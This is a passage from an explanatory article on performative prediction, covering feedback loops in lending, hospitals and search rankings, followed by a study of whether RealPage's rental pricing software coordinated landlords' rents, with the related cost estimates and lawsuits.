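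The two can differ, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin. The same mathematics applies to a lender with two equally large groups of borrowers. Without a score, 70% of the risky group and 30% of the safe group would miss a payment. The lender charges more interest to borrowers with a high predicted risk, which makes them more likely to miss payments. Suppose the risky group's rate of missed payments rises by 0.2 percentage points for every point its predicted risk is above 50%, and the safe group's rate falls by 0.2 points for every point its predicted risk is below 50%.

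A score trained on the original data predicts that 70% of the risky group will miss a payment, but 74% do. The lender retrains the score to predict 74%, and 74.8% miss one. After a few more rounds, the prediction and the actual rate both settle at 75%, which gives the stable model. The optimal model predicts 83.3%, although only 76.7% then miss a payment. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.183 compared with 0.188 for the stable model, because exaggerating the risk leads to higher interest rates, which make the outcomes more extreme and therefore easier to predict.

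In this example, each round of retraining reduces the distance to the stable model to a fifth of what it was. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

- ε measures how much the data can change when the model's parameters change.
- γ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards around its minimum. A larger γ means that the data pin down the best model more firmly.
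- β measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between the current model and the stable one by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if this number is below 1. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. For example, a navigation app might predict how likely a road is to be jammed. If it predicts 50% or more, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear. If it predicts less, they all take the road and jam it. An app that retrains on each day's result will switch between predicting 0% and 100% forever.

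### Why a stable model can still do harm

A stable model's predictions match the outcomes it helps produce, but those outcomes may be bad. Suppose the hospital treats patients whose predicted survival is above 30%, instead of 50%. A score that predicts 40% for group A is now stable, because doctors treat those patients and 40% survive. A score that predicts 10% is also stable, because doctors don't treat them and 10% survive. The hospital could end up with either score, depending on which data it started with. This is possible because the threshold breaks the convergence condition. Lowering the prediction from 31% to 29% lowers survival by 30 points.

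The harmful score is also the more accurate of the two. When the groups are the same size, its average squared error is 0.125, compared with 0.20 for the score that leads to treatment, because an outcome that happens 10% of the time is easier to predict than one that happens 40% of the time. The harmful score is therefore optimal as well as stable, and if the hospital chose its score by performative risk, it would leave group A untreated.

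Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close when the data respond only weakly to the model and the loss satisfies certain conditions. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that the two kinds of model can be far apart outside those conditions, and proposes methods that minimise performative risk directly. Both papers measure success by the decision maker's loss. That works for the hospital only if the loss includes patients' survival, which prediction error leaves out.

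### Several models acting on the same people

Borrowers often deal with more than one lender, and each lender's score can affect whether they repay the others. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner et al., 2022) extends the theory to such cases. A set of models is stable if each has the lowest error on the data that all of them produce together.

Suppose a second lender starts scoring the same borrowers, and its score has the same effect on the risky group as the first lender's. If both keep retraining, their predictions rise from 70% to 78%, then 81.2%, and settle at 83.3%. That matches the rate of missed payments each lender observes, so both scores seem perfectly calibrated. If only one lender used a score, the rate would be 75%. Neither lender can learn this from its own records, which would look the same if 83.3% of these borrowers would have missed a payment under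 any score.

A stable set of models differs from a Nash equilibrium, in which no lender could reduce its error by changing its model, even after accounting for how borrowers would respond. Narang and colleagues consider Nash equilibria more informative, but they can find them efficiently only under an extra condition on how the players' losses interact. Stable sets are easier to find, for example by repeated retraining.

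Researchers have since tried to relax the conditions for reaching stability. *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps* (2025) notes that existing analyses limit how sharply the data can respond to the models and make assumptions about the losses and the game. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that if every player uses a no-regret algorithm, a random draw from the history of all their models is approximately stable, and the approximation improves with time. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average loss, over many rounds, becomes about as low as that of the best single model in hindsight.

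This is a weaker kind of stability, because the individual models may never stop changing. In the navigation example, the app's forecasts could hover just above and below 50%. The road would be jammed on about half of all days, and no fixed forecast would do noticeably better on those days. The result makes stability a less useful sign of a healthy market. If many learning algorithms reach it whatever they do to people, then the fact that several companies' predictions fit the data is little evidence about whether those predictions cause harm.

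### Estimating a prediction's effect from records

Most models are deterministic, so two people with the same characteristics always get the same prediction. Borrowers who received different predictions therefore also differ in their characteristics, which makes it hard for the lender to measure the effect of its score by comparing them. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that when the model is deterministic, the effect of the prediction is not identified without further assumptions.

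With one lender and a stable score, we can't tell from the records whether the score raised the risky group's rate from 70% to 75% or had no effect. The same lack of overlap limits estimates from recommender logs. The hospital also has this problem once it stops treating group A, because its new records contain no treated patients from that group.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give three situations in which records are enough to identify the effect. All three require the organisation to store its predictions, along with people's characteristics and outcomes.

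Some systems add random noise to their predictions, for example to protect privacy. Similar people then get different predictions, and researchers can compare their outcomes. From these records, researchers can identify what would happen under a new model if its predictions fall within the range that the noise covers. But a bank using this method would have to charge people random interest rates, which regulators would be unlikely to allow.

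A prediction's effect on an outcome can be separated from the direct effect of the characteristic it is based on if the model is more complex than that direct effect. Suppose the outcome is a multiple of a characteristic x plus a multiple of the model's prediction, which is x² + 2x. If recorded outcomes follow 4x + 0.5x², the squared term can only have come from the prediction, so the prediction's effect is 0.5 per unit. The prediction also accounts for 0.5 × 2x = x of the 4x, which leaves 3x as the direct effect of the characteristic. This reasoning fails if the direct effect is itself curved, because the prediction might then have no effect and the records would be the same.

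If a lender labels everyone whose predicted risk is above a cut-off "high risk", people just above and just below it are almost identical except for the label, so a jump in missed payments at the cut-off shows the label's effect. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. To apply the estimate to people far from the cut-off, researchers must assume that the label has the same effect on everyone. The method would help a hospital whose patients' predicted survival varied continuously around the treatment threshold, but not the one in the cancer example, where the only predictions are 40% and 80%.

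In simulations based on US census data, each of these conditions let an ordinary learning algorithm recover the effect well enough to predict outcomes under a new model. When none of them held, including the old predictions in the data made the results worse. The simulated effects were designed to satisfy the theory's assumptions, so the simulations confirm that the method works when those assumptions hold, but they don't show how often that happens. One assumption is that a prediction affects only the person it is about. A loan that pushes one company into bankruptcy can also hurt its suppliers, and none of the three methods accounts for that.

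Mendler-Dünner and colleagues advise using such estimates mainly for small updates to a model, because estimates for larger updates depend more heavily on the assumptions. Wager and Xu's price experiments are limited to changes near the current price for a similar reason.

### Adding a little noise to a live system

A company can deliberately introduce a small amount of random variation to detect whether a model's predictions affect its later predictions, as Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2014) propose in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*. Their example is a search engine that predicts whether a page is news. It has learned that news pages get many clicks, so it features the pages it classifies as news. Those pages then get more clicks, which makes them look even more like news.

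Today's and tomorrow's predictions would be similar even without this loop, so a correlation between them shows nothing. The proposed method works as follows:

1. The company adds a small random number to each prediction before using it.
2. The next day, it lets the model make new predictions as usual.
3. It checks whether pages that received a positive number now have higher predictions than pages that received a negative one.

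Because the noise added to the first day's predictions is random, it can be related to the next day's predictions only if the first day's predictions influenced them. If the next day's predictions average 0.06 higher for pages given +0.1 than for pages given −0.1, the feedback is 0.06/0.2, or 0.3 per unit of prediction.

The company needs more pages when the noise is smaller. If predictions naturally vary with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, then the feedback estimate from 10,000 pages has a standard error of about 0.1. The company can reduce this error by first using each page's current prediction to forecast its next one. If that lowers the standard deviation of the unexplained variation to 0.3, the standard error falls to about 0.03. Wager and colleagues also extend the method to nonlinear feedback, such as a sudden increase once a page passes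 the threshold for being featured.

The pilot study used a classifier from a working search engine but didn't add noise to the live system. It used half of about 100,000 historical records to fit the model and added artificial feedback to the other half over five simulated periods. The method recovered the approximate shape of that feedback, even though the rules that generated it violated the method's assumption that feedback simply adds to the next prediction. The pilot shows that the method can find feedback of a known kind, but it doesn't show whether the search engine had any feedback of its own.

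The method also can't show what would happen if the company stopped publishing predictions. It estimates how the effects of higher and lower predictions differ, so it can't identify the average level of feedback, which Wager and colleagues set to zero by convention. It would also miss any change that affects all pages equally, such as publishers writing newsier headlines because the search engine ranks news higher.

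### The power of a search ranking

Outsiders can't add noise to a company's predictions, but they can sometimes change what people see. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) used a browser extension to rearrange search results on Google and Bing. They wanted to measure performative power, which Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) introduced in *Performative Power* as a way to assess digital platforms without first defining their market.

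Performative power is the largest average change in people's outcomes that a firm could cause by switching from its current algorithm to another one in a given set. The outcome could be anything of interest, such as which link someone clicks. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) note in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* that, on a platform connecting two groups, such as creators and viewers, performative power can describe the firm's influence on either group. In the simple model of Hardt and colleagues, a monopoly has the most performative power, and competition reduces it because people can go elsewhere.

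The search experiment examined how strongly a page's position affects clicks, a question raised by a European competition case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price comparison service. Google had moved rival services down its search results and placed its own in a prominent box. How much harm this caused depends partly on the size of the position effect. Ordinary click records can't isolate that effect, because Google puts the results it considers most relevant at the top.

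The extension hid each results page while it loaded, randomly chose one of several arrangements, and displayed the page. This took about 40 milliseconds, too short a time for people to notice. Some arrangements swapped two results, and others hid adverts or shopping boxes. From September 2023 to January 2024, 85 participants used the extension for their everyday searches. The researchers kept 45,625 of the 56,971 clicks after removing each person's first four days and pages the software couldn't read reliably.

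On Google, the top result normally received 43% of clicks. When the extension swapped it with the second result, its share fell to 24%. When it swapped places with the third result, its share fell to about 16%. The effects were larger still when other elements competed for attention. The following estimates are for searches where Google would normally show a shopping box:

| Change to the page | Fall in clicks on the top result |
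|---|---|
| Add the shopping box | 23% |
| Add the box and adverts | 44% |
| Add the box and move the result down one place | 53% |
| Add the box and adverts and move the result down one place | 66% |

The extension could only hide existing elements, so the researchers estimated the effect of adding them by comparing normal pages with pages where they were hidden. These estimates are less certain than the results for simple swaps, because only 3.2% of the clicks came from searches with a shopping box. The results for Bing are even less certain, because they come from roughly 600 searches.

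In every order the researchers tried, the result in first place got the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all these rankings are close to performatively stable, so a search engine that ranked pages by clicks would tend to keep whichever order it started with, and its data would seem to confirm that order. The experiment separates relevance from position by showing the same results in different places. Google's usual top result got more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when moved there. Google's order therefore partly reflects what people want, but much of the top result's advantage comes from its position.

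The estimates assume that the arrangement of results in one search doesn't affect how people behave in later ones. Someone who repeatedly found poor results at the top might start to scroll further or switch search engines. The Commission's investigation had included an experiment on Bing that ended after a week because it affected the quality of results. Mendler-Dünner and her co-authors therefore kept their changes small, and participants in an initial test didn't seem to notice them. The researchers had recruited participants personally or by email, so the sample may not be typical. However, the Commission had reported an effect of similar size in the United Kingdom when a result moved down two places.

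Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also illustrate what such effects could mean for a price comparison site. Suppose Google sends 80% of the visitors who reach the site from other websites, and 70% of those arrive when the site is in one of the top two positions. If moving the site down and adding boxes and adverts reduces its clicks from those positions by about 53%, Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's traffic from other websites. The 80% is close to the Commission's figures, but the 70% is an assumption.

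This calculation covers the immediate loss of clicks, while the case concerned a change that lasted for years. A site that lost 30% of its traffic might buy adverts to win customers back, which would reduce the eventual loss. Or it might earn too little to keep its prices up to date, and then lose the visitors who used to come directly. The participants' searches were too few to make any website respond in these ways, so the experiment doesn't identify the long-run effect.

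## Rental pricing software shared by competing landlords

A landlord who raises the rent in one apartment building loses tenants to nearby buildings, which limits what the landlord can charge. RealPage's software recommends rents for thousands of competing buildings at once. Since 2022, tenants and government lawyers have accused RealPage and many of its customers of using the software to raise rents together. The landlords who have settled deny any wrongdoing.

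RealPage's best-known program was YieldStar, which it later developed into AI Revenue Management. In December 2017, it bought another program, Lease Rent Options (LRO), from a competitor. These programs recommend a rent for each type of apartment and length of lease, which the building's manager can accept, change or ignore. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) cites a report that managers accept 80% to 90% of the recommendations.

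According to RealPage, the software first uses a building's own rents and vacancies to calculate whether a rent should rise, fall or stay the same. It then uses anonymised rents from other sources to estimate the elasticity of demand, meaning the percentage of tenants lost when the rent rises by 1%. The elasticity determines how far the rent should move.

It is unclear from public descriptions whether the software uses the elasticity of a single building or of all the buildings that use it. If one building raises its rent by 1%, its tenants can move to any other building. If every building that uses the software does the same, tenants have fewer places to go, so fewer of them leave. A program that used the whole group's elasticity would therefore recommend higher rents than one that used a single building's, and would maximise the users' combined profit rather than the individual landlord's.

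Calder-Wang and Kim traced the spread of rental pricing software through conference surveys, press releases and management companies' social media pages. In the 50 metropolitan areas they studied, the software covered no apartments in 2005, 25% in 2011 and 34% in 2019. All of the twenty largest management companies used it. The share of buildings using it ranged from 3% in Milwaukee to 44% in Raleigh-Durham, and reached 92% in the city of Irvine, California.

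Pricing software is much more concentrated than building ownership. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is close to 0 for a market of many tiny firms and 10,000 for a monopoly. The US Department of Justice considers a market highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800. In Seattle the index is 61 if each owner counts as a firm, but 2,796 if all the buildings with the same software count as one firm.

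### Two explanations for higher rents

Calder-Wang and Kim consider two ways the software could affect rents. With responsive pricing, users adjust their rents to the market faster than other landlords do. With coordinated pricing, users' rents maximise their joint profit, as if one company owned all their buildings. The software could do both at once.

In a boom, the two are hard to tell apart. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rent that balances supply and demand rises from $1,500 to $1,600:

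1. Landlords without the software are slow to notice and still charge $1,500. Their apartments are now a bargain, so 98% of them fill up.
2. If the software only makes pricing more responsive, users charge $1,600 and fill 95%.
3. If the software only coordinates prices, users also charge more than other landlords. They accept some extra vacancies, because many of the tenants they lose move to buildings owned by other users.

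Users have higher rents and lower occupancy in either case. Now suppose a recession lowers the balancing rent to $1,400. Landlords without the software still charge $1,500 and have many empty apartments, while responsive users cut their rents to $1,400 and stay nearly full. Coordination gives users no reason to charge less than everyone else, so if their rents are lower in a recession, the software must be making pricing more responsive.

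Lower rents among the software's users during a recession aren't evidence against coordination. If the software cuts rents by $100 in response to the recession but coordination adds $20, its users still charge $80 less than their competitors.

A second approach is to compare users' rents and occupancy between areas where few landlords have the software and areas where many do. In a recession, slow landlords overcharge and lose tenants to users. As more landlords adopt the software, fewer tenants come from overpriced buildings, so each user's rent and occupancy both fall. In a boom, slow landlords attract tenants by undercharging. As more of them adopt the software, users compete with fewer bargains, so their rents and occupancy both rise.

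If landlords are coordinating, by contrast, rents rise and occupancy falls as more of them adopt the software. As the group of users grows, a tenant who leaves one user's building is more likely to move to another user's, so the group can raise rents further.

| | Responsive pricing, recession | Responsive pricing, boom | Coordinated pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' rents compared with non-users' | lower | higher | the same or higher |
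| Users' occupancy compared with non-users' | higher | lower | lower |
| Users' rents as adoption increases | fall | rise | rise |
| Users' occupancy as adoption increases | falls | rises | falls |

If rents rise with adoption while occupancy falls, responsive pricing can't be the whole explanation. But landlords' costs could produce the same pattern. In the standard model, a landlord sets the rent so that

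(rent − cost) / rent = 1 / elasticity

where the cost is what the landlord spends by having one more apartment occupied, and the elasticity is written as a positive number. A landlord who acts alone, with a cost of $1,200 and an elasticity of 4, charges $1,600. If the landlord belongs to a coordinated group with an elasticity of 3, the rent is $1,800. But a landlord who acts alone also charges $1,800 if the cost is $1,350. If costs happen to be higher where more landlords use the software, rents will be higher there and more apartments will stay empty, even though nobody is coordinating. Researchers observe the rents but not the costs, so by Basse and Bojinov's test the effect of coordination is not identified without a further assumption.

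### Recession and recovery

The data cover 2005 to 2019 and come from Moody's, which surveys building managers each year about rents and occupancy. By 2019 the data included 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments, about half of all US apartments let at market rents. Calder-Wang and Kim compared users of the software with landlords in the same metropolitan area whose buildings had started in the same quarter of the rent distribution. They also adjusted for features such as a building's age and whether it had a pool.

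| Year | Users' rents compared with non-users' | Users' occupancy compared with non-users' |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | −3.7% | +0.4 points (not significant) |
| 2013 | +1.3% | −0.5 points |
| 2015 | +2.7% | −0.7 points |
| 2017 | +2.4% | −0.7 points |

These results fit responsive pricing, and Calder-Wang and Kim call the evidence for it strong. The evidence for lower rents in 2009 is convincing because several methods give the same result. Relative to non-users' rents, users' rents were also lower in cities where unemployment had risen more. The evidence that users filled more apartments in the recession is weaker. A simpler statistical method gives a significant occupancy gain of 0.3 points in 2009, while another gives a loss of 0.5 points that is not significant.

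The method that finds a loss was designed to account for landlords who adopt the software because of their buildings' prospects. It predicts whether a building has the software from how common the software is in the other cities where its management company works. For example, a company with many buildings in Seattle is more likely to use the software in Milwaukee. This method also estimates that users' rents were about 16% lower in 2009, so the direction of the effect on rents is much more certain than its size.

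The recovery is harder to interpret. Landlords using the software still charged about 2% more than others in 2018, when even slow landlords had had years to catch up after the recession. Coordination could explain this, but Calder-Wang and Kim mention a third possibility. Many property managers follow a rule of thumb to keep the building full, which can mean charging less than the most profitable rent. Software that corrected this would raise rents permanently without any coordination.

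Comparing users with non-users also can't measure the software's total effect on rents. If landlords who use the software raise their rents, other landlords face less competition and can raise theirs. In the simplest version of the coordination model, all apartments are identical and non-users charge just below the users' rent. The difference between the two groups would then be close to zero, however much the software had raised rents across the city.

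### Neighbourhoods with many users

Calder-Wang and Kim next compared users in different neighbourhoods of the same metropolitan area, using census tracts. They estimate that if the share of apartments using YieldStar rose from 0 to 100%, YieldStar users' rents would rise by about 4% and their occupancy would fall by 4 percentage points. For LRO, rents would rise by about 7% and occupancy would fall by nearly 6 percentage points. The share of apartments using one program had no clear effect on the rents of landlords who used the other.

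Coordination would produce this pattern. Growing demand in the neighbourhoods where landlords adopt the software is an unlikely alternative explanation, because it should raise occupancy as well as rents. The pattern doesn't rule out higher costs, for the reason given above. The result for YieldStar's rents is also fragile. When the comparison covers only neighbourhoods within the same submarket, the estimate halves to 2% and is no longer significant, although the fall in occupancy remains.

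RealPage's purchase of LRO could have been a better test, because it combined two groups of users without changing anyone's costs. If RealPage had started coordinating the two groups, rents should have risen most where YieldStar and LRO had each had a large share. Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant effect on rents or occupancy in the following year. There may have been no coordination to extend, but RealPage has also said that neither program can access the other's database. If they kept running separately, the purchase wouldn't have affected rents even if each program was coordinating its own users.

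### Testing which model fits the rents

To separate coordination from costs, Calder-Wang and Kim used a structural model, which is a model of how people choose, fitted to data so that researchers can calculate what would happen in situations they haven't observed. It covers ten cities, including Atlanta, Los Angeles and Seattle. Economists call the procedure a conduct test, because it asks which kind of behaviour by firms best explains their prices. It has four steps:

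1. Estimate how many tenants each building would lose to every other building if it raised its rent. The model uses rents, occupancy and survey data on which kinds of household live in which kinds of home.
2. Calculate the markup (rent minus cost) that each landlord would choose to maximise its own profit, and the markup that would maximise the joint profit of everyone using the same program.
3. Subtract each markup from the actual rent, which gives two different estimates of the building's costs.
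4. Check which set of costs is more plausible.

The fourth step relies on features of the local market that affect how much a landlord can charge but shouldn't affect the cost of having a tenant. Calder-Wang and Kim use a building's similarity to its competitors in age, number of bedrooms and quality.

Suppose two similar buildings use the software, and both have an elasticity of 4. Tenants who leave the first mostly move to buildings that also use the software, while tenants who leave the second mostly move to buildings that don't. The first building's rent is $1,800 and the second's is $1,600. If landlords act alone, the formula above implies costs of $1,350 and $1,200. If users coordinate, the first building's markup reflects an elasticity of 3, and the implied cost is $1,200 for both buildings. Coordination is the better explanation because there is no obvious reason why a building should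 cost more to run when its neighbours use the same software.

In the actual data, a building loses about 3.3% of its tenants on average when it alone raises rent by 1%, but only about 1.3% when every building in the sample does the same, so coordination could be profitable. The test statistic is positive if the rents are better explained by landlords maximizing joint profit, and negative if they are better explained by each maximizing its own. Values above about 2 or below about -2 are statistically significant.

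| Comparison | Period | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination among YieldStar users | 2009–2017 | 2.82 |
| Coordination among LRO users | 2009–2017 | 2.21 |
| Coordination between YieldStar users and LRO users | 2009–2017 | 0.46 |
| Coordination among all RealPage customers after the purchase | 2018–2019 | 1.48 |

The paper's text gives slightly higher values for the first two rows (2.93 and 2.67), but the conclusion is the same. Among landlords who used the same program, rents fit a model of joint profit maximization better than one of individual profit maximization. There is no significant evidence of coordination between users of different programs, or of full coordination among all RealPage customers after 2017.

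The test is much better evidence than the neighbourhood comparison because it uses an explicit assumption about costs that other researchers can examine. That assumption could still be wrong. For example, if similar new buildings tend to cluster in districts where maintenance wages are rising, then a building's resemblance to its competitors is related to its costs. The test also compares only two models. If landlords behave in some third way, it favours whichever model is closer to their behaviour, even if neither describes it well.

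### Why the estimates are $25, $53 and $70

For 2019, the difference between the two markups averages $24.90 per apartment per month, or 1.4% of the average rent in the sample. RealPage's figures imply that about 4.2 million US apartments used its software in 2023, so the total would be about $105 million a month, or $1.26 billion a year, although the paper gives $1.5 billion a year. Applying the average nationwide assumes that users in the rest of the country resemble those in the ten cities.

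Calder-Wang and Kim regard $25 as a lower bound because the estimate assumes non-users' rents stay fixed. Non-users would probably raise their rents too, but there is no model of how slow or inattentive landlords would react, so the total effect is unknown.

The $25 estimate also leaves out the effect of more responsive pricing, because it compares coordinated users with users who have the same software but act alone. In a rough calculation for Seattle, Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that responsiveness lowered users' rents in 2009 by more than coordination raised them. For that year, the questions of whether the software raised rents and whether coordination did could therefore have opposite answers. By 2019 both effects were raising rents.

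Calder-Wang and Kim's slides for a Federal Trade Commission conference on 24 February 2026 give $53 instead. The paper, dated six days earlier, contains both figures. The $53 figure assumes that YieldStar and LRO users all coordinate as a single group, which raises the markup because more of the tenants who leave one user's building move into another's. The slides' summary omits this assumption. The test for full coordination among all RealPage customers was not significant, so $25 is the better-supported figure.

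In December 2024 the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, estimated that coordination between landlords cost tenants in buildings with the software an average of $70 a month in 2023. This was about 4% of their rent and came to $3.8 billion in total. The council assumed that landlords coordinated, citing an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's work, and didn't test this itself.

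The method in the CEA's appendix starts from two elasticities in a 2024 draft by Calder-Wang and Kim: 4.79 for one building and 1.93 for all rental apartments. It assumes that the elasticity for a group of users falls from the first figure toward the second in proportion to the group's share of apartments. If one program covers 20% of a city's apartments, the group's elasticity is 4.79 − 0.2 × 2.86, or about 4.22. A coordinated rent of $1,800 then implies a cost of about $1,373. A landlord with that cost and an elasticity of 4.79 would charge about $1,736 when acting alone, so coordination costs each tenant $64 a month.

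| Estimate | Year of rents | Who coordinates | How it was calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 (Calder-Wang and Kim's paper) | 2019 | Users of the same program | Model of individual buildings in ten cities |
| $53 (Calder-Wang and Kim's slides) | 2019 | All RealPage customers | The same model |
| $70 (CEA) | 2023 | Users of the same program | Two elasticities and each program's local share |

The gap between $25 and $70 probably comes from the CEA's shortcut for groups. Calder-Wang and Kim's model estimates which buildings tenants would actually move to, and about 79% of those who leave a building in the sample choose a home outside the sample, often in a smaller property. A landlord therefore recovers few of its lost tenants through other users of the same program. Rising rents explain little of the gap, since $70 is also a much larger percentage of rent. The older elasticities don't explain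 it either, because the 2026 paper's figures of 3.26 and 1.30 raise the result in the example above from $64 to $109. The CEA describes its figures as informative about the size of the cost, not as precise values. It also notes that if landlords would have coordinated without the software, the cost is not attributable to algorithmic pricing.

### What the test doesn't show about the algorithm

Calder-Wang and Kim use "coordination" to mean only that rents fit a model of joint profit. They had no access to the algorithm, so they don't claim to know how it produces such rents or whether anyone broke the law. Their slides add that the results are not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing. They list several ways in which coordinated rents could arise:

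- RealPage might have programmed the software to maximise joint profit.
- Learning algorithms might have discovered by trial and error that high rents pay when competitors' rents are also high.
- The software might treat each building as a monopoly and ignore how competitors respond.
- The software might underestimate how many tenants leave when rents rise.

The last of these could come from an ordinary statistical mistake. When demand rises, rents and occupancy rise together. An analyst who ignored this would conclude that higher rents drive away few tenants, and software based on that estimate would recommend rents that were too high. This could happen even if the software were designed to maximize each landlord's profit separately.

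Better experiments could also lead a pricing company to recommend prices close to those of a coordinated group. Cluster-randomised price tests like Airbnb's reduce interference, but they measure how customers respond when all the prices in a cluster rise together. The company would recommend near-coordinated prices if it used that elasticity to advise each seller separately. Calder-Wang and Kim raise this possibility, citing Holtz and colleagues' experiment.

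RealPage might not want to coordinate its customers. Calder-Wang and Kim cite the economist Joseph Harrington's argument that a vendor should recommend competitive prices, because a landlord who expects inflated recommendations has less reason to buy the software. They reply that coordinated rents rise as more landlords join, which could help a vendor keep its customers. Rents alone can't settle the question, but an authority with access to the code and internal documents might.

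### Shared information without collusion

RealPage's software pools data from many landlords, and this could raise rents even if each landlord acts alone. Suppose two landlords each notice that their buildings are unusually full. Each might be lucky, or demand might be rising across the city, so they raise rents cautiously. If they learn that both buildings are full, they can be more confident that demand is rising and raise rents further. Their rents then rise together without any agreement, because both landlords have better information about demand.

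*Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for separating this effect from collusion. Researchers don't know what each landlord knew when setting the rent, so the January draft allows for every possible pattern of information. It calculates the range of costs at which the observed rents would make sense if landlords made each decision independently, whether they knew more or less about the market. If a building's true costs are plausibly inside that range, shared information could explain its rent. Otherwise, explaining the rent would require something more, such as a threat to punish landlords who undercut the others.

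This approach needs weaker assumptions but doesn't produce a single estimate. It also shows a limit of the conduct test, which compares a joint-profit model with a simple model of landlords acting alone. Rents might fit the joint-profit model better than the simple one and still fit a model in which independent landlords share information. Two of the draft's four authors wrote the original paper, so they evidently don't consider its test conclusive.

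### Full buildings

A different objection is that coordination can't raise rents much when apartments are nearly full. Doane, Froeb and colleagues, in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, point out that a full building can't take in tenants from a competitor that raises its rent. Suppose one landlord raises the rent and six tenants want to move to the building next door. If that building has only two empty apartments, at least four tenants must stay or look further away. When buildings are nearly full, a landlord can therefore already charge a high rent without coordinating. Average US apartment occupancy was 94.3% in February 2026.

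Doane and colleagues use this to explain why the estimated effect is so small. They cite the 2024 draft's estimate of a rent increase of about 1.5%, compared with overcharges of 10% or more in typical cartels. They also argue that the software could lower rents. A landlord who can't predict demand may leave an apartment empty, hoping to find a tenant who will pay more next month, and better forecasts reduce the value of waiting. Sharing occupancy data could also increase competition, because a landlord who knows that the building next door has many vacancies has a reason to cut rents.

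These arguments rely on theory and computer simulations, and two of the four authors have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases. The capacity argument is sound, but it only explains why the effect might be small, and a 1.5% increase for millions of tenants is still a lot of money. The claim that sharing data lowers rents and fills apartments fits the evidence less well, because Calder-Wang and Kim found higher rents and lower occupancy during the recovery and in neighbourhoods with more users of the same program.

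Researchers also disagree about how to model the market. The conduct test treats each year's rents as a single decision, while Doane and colleagues emphasise the value of keeping an apartment free for a later tenant. That value is a cost of letting the apartment now, and it could bias the test if it varies with how closely a building resembles its competitors. Calder-Wang and Kim think a model that ignores this timing is reasonable for leases of a year or more, but warn against using it for hotels or airlines.

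### Petrol stations with and without competitors

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues, used a simpler method to separate better pricing from weaker competition. It compared stations that had one local competitor with stations that had none. A station without a competitor can use software to respond faster to demand, but it has nobody to coordinate with. If better pricing were the only effect, margins (profits per litre) should have risen in both kinds of market. Calder-Wang and Kim report that prices rose after stations adopted the software where two stations competed, but not where a station had the market to itself. According to Doane and colleagues, margins rose by about 28% where both competitors adopted it.

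The monopoly stations stand in for the missing control group, since they have the software but not the competition it might weaken. This comparison works only if the software's other benefits are similar in both kinds of market. They might not be if, for example, stations with competitors had more to gain from watching costs or traffic closely. The researchers also had no record of which stations had bought software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how prices behaved. And the result doesn't show how prices rose. Algorithms could have learned to avoid price cuts, or competition could have weakened in some other way.

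The petrol study would be hard to repeat with apartments because almost every apartment building in a large city has competitors, which leaves almost no monopoly landlords for comparison. The study still shows that pricing software can weaken competition in a real market. Earlier work had shown this mainly in simulations.

Doane and colleagues contrast the 28% with the small effect on rents, and attribute the difference to petrol stations rarely running out of room for customers. But the 28% is an increase in the margin, while the 1.5% is an increase in the whole rent. With an elasticity of 3.26, a landlord acting alone who charges about $1,800 has a margin of roughly $550, so a $25 rent increase raises that margin by about 5%. This is still much smaller than 28%, but the gap is narrower than it first appears.

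### Settlements instead of findings

The Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025. It accused RealPage of reducing competition between landlords and of monopolising the market for this kind of software. Calder-Wang and Kim's slides summarise the settlement the department proposed in November 2025. RealPage must stop using competitors' non-public data when it recommends rents, remove features that limit rent cuts, and keep non-public data out of discussions at its user meetings. Doane and colleagues add that RealPage may use only data at least twelve months old. RealPage paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing, and no court found that it had broken antitrust law.

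Landlords have settled separately with governments. Blackstone's LivCor agreed to pay penalties as part of a $7 million deal with nine states (Law360, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*), and Willow Bridge reached a settlement with the Department of Justice in the same federal case (Law360, *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*). New York has gone further and banned algorithmic pricing in rental markets, and RealPage is challenging that law on constitutional grounds.

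The largest payment comes from lawsuits by tenants, which a federal court in Tennessee is hearing together. On 15 October 2026 the court gave final approval to settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and management companies. It found the terms fair and adequate, according to Strupp (2026) in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. Despite that headline, the claims against RealPage and the remaining defendants continue, according to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*. Two days before the approval, Beck (2026) reported in *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks* that the judge had refused to let state attorneys general join talks about a possible further settlement, though he would consider their objections to it.

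None of these outcomes required a court to decide how much the software had raised rents. *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, Angeion Group's official website for the tenants' settlements, states that the court has not decided who is right. The landlords settled to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. The size of the settlement fund does not measure the harm either. The fund covers seven years of rent but equals about three and a half months of the $105 million a month that Calder-Wang and Kim estimate, and the 41 companies manage only some of the apartments.

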